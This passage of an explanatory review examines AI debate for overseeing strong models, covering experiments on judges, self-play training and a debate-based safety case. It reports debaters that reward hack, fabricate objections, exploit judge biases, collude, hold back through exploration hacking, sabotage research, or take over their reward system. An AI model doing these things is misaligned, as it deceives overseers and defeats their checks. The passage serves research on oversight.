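Experiments with more recent models show more clearly when debate helps a judge who has the same information as the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether the solution was right, and a weaker model made the final decision. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

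They measured judges by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. A judge that approves everything does badly on this measure even if most of the solutions are right. The table shows how many points debate added, and how often the judge checked the solution for itself in the cases it decided correctly:

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (95% interval) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
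|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

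The size of the gap in general ability doesn't explain these results. Qwen3.5-122B could solve 74 percent of the programming problems alone and its judge could solve 65 percent, a gap of nine points. The gap was also nine points for the gpt-oss models, but debate helped only the Qwen judge.

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better at this than the judge, although it was better at solving problems. Those judges also tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of checking it. Because both weaknesses occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show whether fixing only one would make debate work. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

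Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

A single critique helped judges nearly as much as a full debate. The judge in the first pair scored 66 when it saw only the solution, 85 when it also saw the critic's opening statement, and 83 after the full debate. In all three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict after the opening statement as after the full debate at least 94 percent of the time. Extra text alone did not explain the improvement, because in the two Qwen pairs a second consultant that defended its own solution made no significant difference to one judge and made the other worse.

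A better judge can replace much of what the critic adds. Elasky and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B judge the same transcripts as the smaller Qwen3.5-35B. Without a critic, the larger judge scored 80.5 and the smaller one 69.2. With a critic, both scored about 83, so the gain from debate was 3.3 points for the larger judge and 14.0 for the smaller one. Simpler instructions also made the smaller judge better without a critic and reduced its gain from debate to 7.3 points.

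Before relying on debate, a company could test for both conditions by collecting programs with known flaws, measuring whether the critic finds more of the flaws than the judge does, and reading the judge's reasoning to see whether it checks the critic's claims. But no participant in these experiments had a reason to lie. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and in the successful pairs the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. Such a judge benefits from an honest critic, but it might also follow a critic that the supplier controls.

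### People and models as judges

People may use debates differently than models do. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological subjects. One subject was supersonic passenger aircraft, which some people think never existed. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the subject.

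Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). In a separate group, accuracy did not change significantly after consultancy (51.3 to 48.8 percent). This supports debate, but the debate group started with more wrong answers, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished nine points apart, and with only 80 to 90 people in each, that difference could easily be chance. People were still wrong 42 percent of the time after reading the debate.

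Confident judges were more reliable. Of all the people who judged a statement just after reading a debate about it, 61 percent were right. Among the 28 percent who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, three quarters were right. A company could use reported confidence to decide which verdicts to review, as long as a persuasive debater can't make judges falsely confident.

The results for model judges were mixed:

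| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Gemma's accuracy started well above chance and ended slightly below it, so a debate between much stronger models can make a weak judge less accurate.

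The paper's title overstates the contrast between people and models. Most of the models started with high accuracy and had little room to improve, while people started close to chance. Carro and colleagues tried to correct for this by instructing half of the model judges to hold a false belief about each subject. Accuracy then started near 50 percent and rose to about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but didn't change significantly for the other three commercial models. This comparison is also imperfect, because a model told both to hold a belief and to revise it if the arguments are strong enough may be following whichever instruction it gives more weight.

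### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, a company can ask several. When judges make independent mistakes and each is right 57.6 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 61 percent of the time, and a majority of seven is right 66 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take about 70 judges. Panels work much better when each judge is good. Khan and colleagues pooled the verdicts of up to six people on each question, giving more weight to confident verdicts, and accuracy after debate rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent.

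Carro and colleagues also found that grouping people's answers and taking a vote helped. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate for several minutes before giving a final answer brought no further improvement.

Panels of models gained much less. The majority vote of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold false beliefs, was right 50.5 percent of the time before the debate and 53.8 percent after it, which is not a significant change. Seven copies did no better than three. Requiring the three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent.

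Judges that were copies of one model tended to give in to the more common view. In panels of seven copies, a judge in the minority dropped a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges dropped right answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 percent of the time, and discussion raised the panel's accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone. Still, it is consistent with results from peer prediction and betting markets, where copies of one model add little independent information.

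For the payment code, this favours having several people or different models vote before they see each other's opinions, although voting can't remove errors they all share.

### A weak honest debater against a strong liar

A dominant model may be less persuasive when it lies. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, then had them argue for and against those views. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Yet when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those against the debater's belief as better written, particularly in clarity and relevance.

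This gives the honest side some advantage, but only against an opponent that knows it is lying. The honest side has no such advantage if the supplier's model believes its flawed code is safe. The models in the experiment also preferred to defend whatever view they thought the judge held, even when they disagreed with it. Debaters who spoke second in each round also had a significant advantage, so the company shouldn't always let the supplier's model speak second.

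There is hardly any evidence on debates between a strong dishonest debater and a weak honest one, which is the case that matters most when one participant is dominant. Kenton and colleagues (in their main experiments), Elasky and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues (in their work with human judges) all used the same model for both debaters. The closest data come from a tournament in which Khan and colleagues had 20 different debaters argue against one another about the science fiction stories.

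Their ratings allow a rough estimate. The GPT-4-Turbo debater had a rating of 141 and a GPT-3.5 debater had a rating of −60, a gap of about 200 points. When both debaters were GPT-4-Turbo, the model judge chose the right answer 76 percent of the time. By the Elo formula, this means that having the right answer was also worth about 200 points. If it is worth that much to every debater, the honest side's chances are:

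| Gap between the debaters | Honest side is stronger | Honest side is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 76% | 76% |
| 200 points | 91% | 50% |
| 400 points | 97% | 24% |

An honest GPT-3.5 would therefore win about half its debates against a lying GPT-4-Turbo. With a 400-point gap, the judge would be wrong three times out of four. These estimates probably overstate how often a weaker honest debater would win, because Khan and colleagues found that less persuasive debaters gained less from having the right answer. They are also rough, because the ratings are averages over several judges and the 76 percent comes from one.

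Another finding from the same experiments suggests that a weak honest debater is a serious problem. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 67 percent, the debater with the right answer used poor evidence, often missing a quotation that would have settled the question. In 26 percent, it failed to respond properly to its opponent. Judges overlooked or misread something in only 25 percent. These honest debaters were as capable as their opponents and could read the whole story. A weaker critic would probably miss more, especially in 200,000 lines of code.

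A direct test would keep the judge the same and change only the gap in ability between the debaters. A company could plant flaws in old versions of its payment code, have its strongest model defend the code, and measure how quickly the judge's accuracy falls as the critics get weaker.

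## Training a model against a copy of itself

If an honest critic loses to a stronger liar, the company can look for a critic as strong as the liar. When the strongest available model wrote the payment code, the only such critic may be another copy of that model. In 2018, OpenAI proposed training debaters by self-play, in which one model plays both sides and learns from each side's wins and losses. Both copies have the same skills, and the company can give them the same computing time. As the model gets better at defending bad code, it should also get better at attacking it.

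Prover-estimator debate requires that the critic can use whatever the prover knows. Self-play comes close to meeting this condition, but only if both copies see the same material. If the copy that wrote the code has notes and test results, the critic needs them too. The company also has to control the critic's instructions and rewards, which it can't do if the supplier runs both copies.

### What a copy does not equalise

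The judge is still weaker than both debaters. If the judge has a weakness that helps one side more than the other, equally skilled debaters will both exploit it, and the side it favours will win.

The two sides may not be equally easy to argue. Suppose Alice always defends the code and Bob always attacks it. When the code is sound, Bob has nothing true to say against it. If the judge rejects sound code 15 percent of the time after a made-up objection and 2 percent of the time after Bob concedes, Bob gets more reward on average by making one up. Training will tend to teach him to make up objections even if the difference is small. Letting both copies choose their answers avoids this problem, but they may then agree and have nothing to debate.

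Copies may also overlook the same things. Suppose a model misses 30 percent of the flaws in its own code. A different reviewer that also misses 30 percent, but has unrelated blind spots, would leave 9 percent undetected, while a copy might leave all 30 percent. Overconfidence is one error that copies share. When a model debates itself, the two copies' chances of winning must average 50 percent, but *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that both copies expected to win. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* similarly worried that a critic from the judge's own model family may miss the same errors as the judge.

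### Whether copies would protect each other

Two copies might prefer cooperating to exposing each other's mistakes. Debate discourages this with a zero-sum payoff, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The two rewards often add up to one, so if Alice gets r, Bob gets 1 − r. If Bob's silence about a flaw raises Alice's reward from 0.2 to 0.9, his own falls from 0.8 to 0.1. Taking turns winning wouldn't help them either, because each would average 0.5, the same as two equal players who compete. Peer prediction lacks this protection, since two models that agree on a false report can both earn more.

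The argument fails if the copies share a goal outside the debate. Suppose both want the company to deploy the code, and each values deployment as much as v units of debate reward. If r is also the chance of deployment, Bob loses 0.7 in reward by staying silent but gains 0.7v, so silence is better for him whenever v is more than 1. A zero-sum payoff therefore removes the incentive to collude for reward, but not an incentive that comes from a shared goal.

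Training might weaken such a goal, since it strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. But it can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls it exploration hacking when a model avoids a rewarding strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never mention a certain kind of flaw. One test the sketch suggests is to train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. The test is less convincing if Bob might be holding back too.

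The payoff also stays zero-sum only while the system that assigns rewards is secure. OpenAI warned in 2018 that a strong enough misaligned debater might gain control of that system and let both sides win.

### From reading tests to mathematics

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on data from self-play and tested them on stories that the judge couldn't read. They found that model judges answered more accurately when the debaters had learned to win debates. Training consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy.

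Those debaters had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose the right answer itself. In 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems, and Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment. The first group's paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), describes both.

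Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. One copy proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win by raising baseless objections to correct solutions. The model could already solve most of the problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words.

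Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse because correct solutions only have to receive more reward on average than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 30 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones, training still favours correct solutions, although the judge rejects most of them. Such a judge might help train a model to write better payment code, but the company couldn't rely on the judge's verdict about any particular program.

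### Less reward hacking under debate

A model is reward hacking when it earns reward by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate reduces this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training. On its own, the judge solved 67 percent of the problems held back for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

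Under ordinary AI feedback, the judge read Alice's solution and decided whether her final answer was correct. Under debate, Bob first wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes favoured Alice, she scored 0.75 and Bob scored 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model on verified answers, with no judge.

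| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, with debate | 74.7% | Stays near its peak |
| Verified answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45 percent. This share is uncertain because the researchers ran the verified-answer training only once. If that training's true peak were 75.9 percent, the lower end of the reported interval, debate would have closed about two thirds of the gap.

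Without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training and held. Accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak itself, because a company training a model to write payment code has no answer key to show when to stop training. It needs a method that doesn't get worse if training goes on too long.

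Without a critic, Alice learned to influence the judge in ways that had nothing to do with mathematics. One of these habits appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice still took shortcuts, but she didn't develop the same habits. The judge's verdicts also stayed about as closely related to the truth as before.

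Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Reward hacking began sooner, and a single critique protected the judge less than before. Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique restored accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with one critique.

The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. During training she stopped following this instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They describe this as a mild test. A goal learned in earlier training might be harder to remove than an instruction.

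### What the critic learned

Training improved the solutions more than it improved the critic's honesty. In some runs, Bob was told to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely conceded by the end, because his reward depended on the judge rejecting Alice's answer. With the weakened judge, he regularly invented quotations and errors. Critics without such training seem to do this less. Elasky and colleagues found fabricated objections at rates of 0.8 to 1.7 percent on visual puzzles and 3.0 to 10.7 percent on programming problems, although they used different models and tasks.

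In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will usually end with the players exploiting the judge unless the rules restrict the players. But a 150-word limit may leave an honest critic too little room to explain a subtle flaw in the payment code.

In another test, the researchers kept Alice fixed and used verified answers to train Bob. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic as strong as the author may therefore find a flaw but fail to convince a weaker judge of it.

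Debate training is also slower. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions, so the model took longer to reach its peak. Alice and Bob shared one set of weights, so learning one role could interfere with the other. Separate weights would avoid this but double the memory needed.

It isn't clear that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than no critic, and they concluded that training both sides was essential. But *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that, in tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. Its method approximates training by generating several outputs and selecting those the judge scores highest.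 Selection can't teach a model behaviour that it almost never produces, which may explain the difference. If a fixed critic is enough, the company could use a different model as the critic and reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

Training rewards debaters for finding a judge's systematic errors, which recur whenever it sees a certain kind of claim. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), whose argument Carro and colleagues summarise, show that such errors could let a dishonest debater win. An equally capable opponent may not prevent this, because the judge can reject a true objection however well the opponent presents it.

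Voudouris and co-authors argue that the worst claim a debater can reach matters more than the judge's average accuracy. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1 percent of small claims and always makes the same mistakes. Alice has 100 ways to defend unsafe payment code, each ending in a different small claim. The chance that the judge gets at least one of those claims wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

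The proposed remedy is a jury of judges with different weaknesses. If three judges have unrelated blind spots and the majority decides, they get only about 0.03 percent of claims wrong, and Alice's chance falls to 3 percent. With three copies of one judge, it would stay at 63 percent. But if Alice is capable enough to find 10,000 ways to defend the code, her chance rises to about 95 percent even against the diverse jury.

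Voudouris and co-authors leave several questions about juries open, including how much weight to give confident jurors, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether juries should include both people and models. Carro and colleagues tested panels, but their results only partly answer these questions because the debaters defended assigned statements and couldn't search for claims the jury would misjudge.

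Human jurors' blind spots are also likely to be related. According to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), even trained judges make statistical errors and are prone to hindsight bias and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure they hear). The UK's AI Security Institute treats systematic human error as an open research problem in its *Cognitive Science* agenda.

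Making the judge a copy of the debaters too may not solve the problem. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) finds that training a model against its own judgments fails when the judge has no reference answer, because the training rewards convincing answers whether or not they are correct.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The institute's 2025 sketch outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that developed it. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about twelve hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The argument depends on four claims:

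1. Training has taught the debaters to play close to their best.
2. When they play this well, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further debate training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The sketch supports the second claim by comparing debate with a hypothetical process that would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a human judge about each line of debate. This process would take far too long to run. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full process, and that the full process's answers would mostly be true. Obfuscated arguments could make the debate's answers differ from those of the full process, and systematic errors by judges could make the full process's answers false. The sketch suggests letting debaters block kinds of claims that people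 often misjudge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also looks for partial remedies in the design of the debate.

The sketch cites Arnesen and co-authors' work as part of the limited evidence available in 2025. Later results from Kenton and colleagues give the first claim some support. When they had earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob play each other, neither side clearly improved after about 40 percent of training. This suggests that training had settled, but debaters can settle on a strategy that isn't their best. According to the sketch, ruling this out requires exploration guarantees (evidence that the model isn't passing up much larger rewards), which nobody yet knows how to get.

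The sketch was written with prover-estimator debate in mind, while Kenton and colleagues used a simpler format. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested the prover-estimator protocol with reinforcement learning on long reading tasks. They found misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.1 percent of them are bad, or one per run on average. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of sabotage in one run is about one in nine million. If a more capable agent needs only three, the chance is 8 percent. The risk is also higher if the bad actions are coordinated, because an agent could take ten in one run and none in the next nine with the same average error rate. The sketch therefore requires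 the runs to be isolated from each other, but includes the caveat that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

### What a large capability gap does to the argument

The sketch needs to assume that the agent is not extremely superhuman, partly to rule out an agent that manipulates its own training. A much more capable agent might also do more harm with each error, or persuade people to relax the restrictions on it.

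Self-play keeps the debaters equal as they improve, but the human judge doesn't improve with them. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier work in which simple methods seemed to help people supervise models. It finds that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The sketch also uses a model to imitate human judges, and the developer has to show that this model can't deliberately misrepresent them. This is harder to show if the developer needs a more capable judge to follow the debate.

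The sketch takes the view that no one can make a strong safety argument of this kind with current techniques. It also covers only low-stakes settings, where a few errors can't do much damage. The payment code doesn't qualify, since a single flaw could cost customers millions before further training corrected the model.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use safety cases to consider hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after it is finished. For the payment code, following the established practice would mean building in transfer limits and a way to reverse transfers from the beginning, so that a flaw missed by both debaters and the judge would do less damage.
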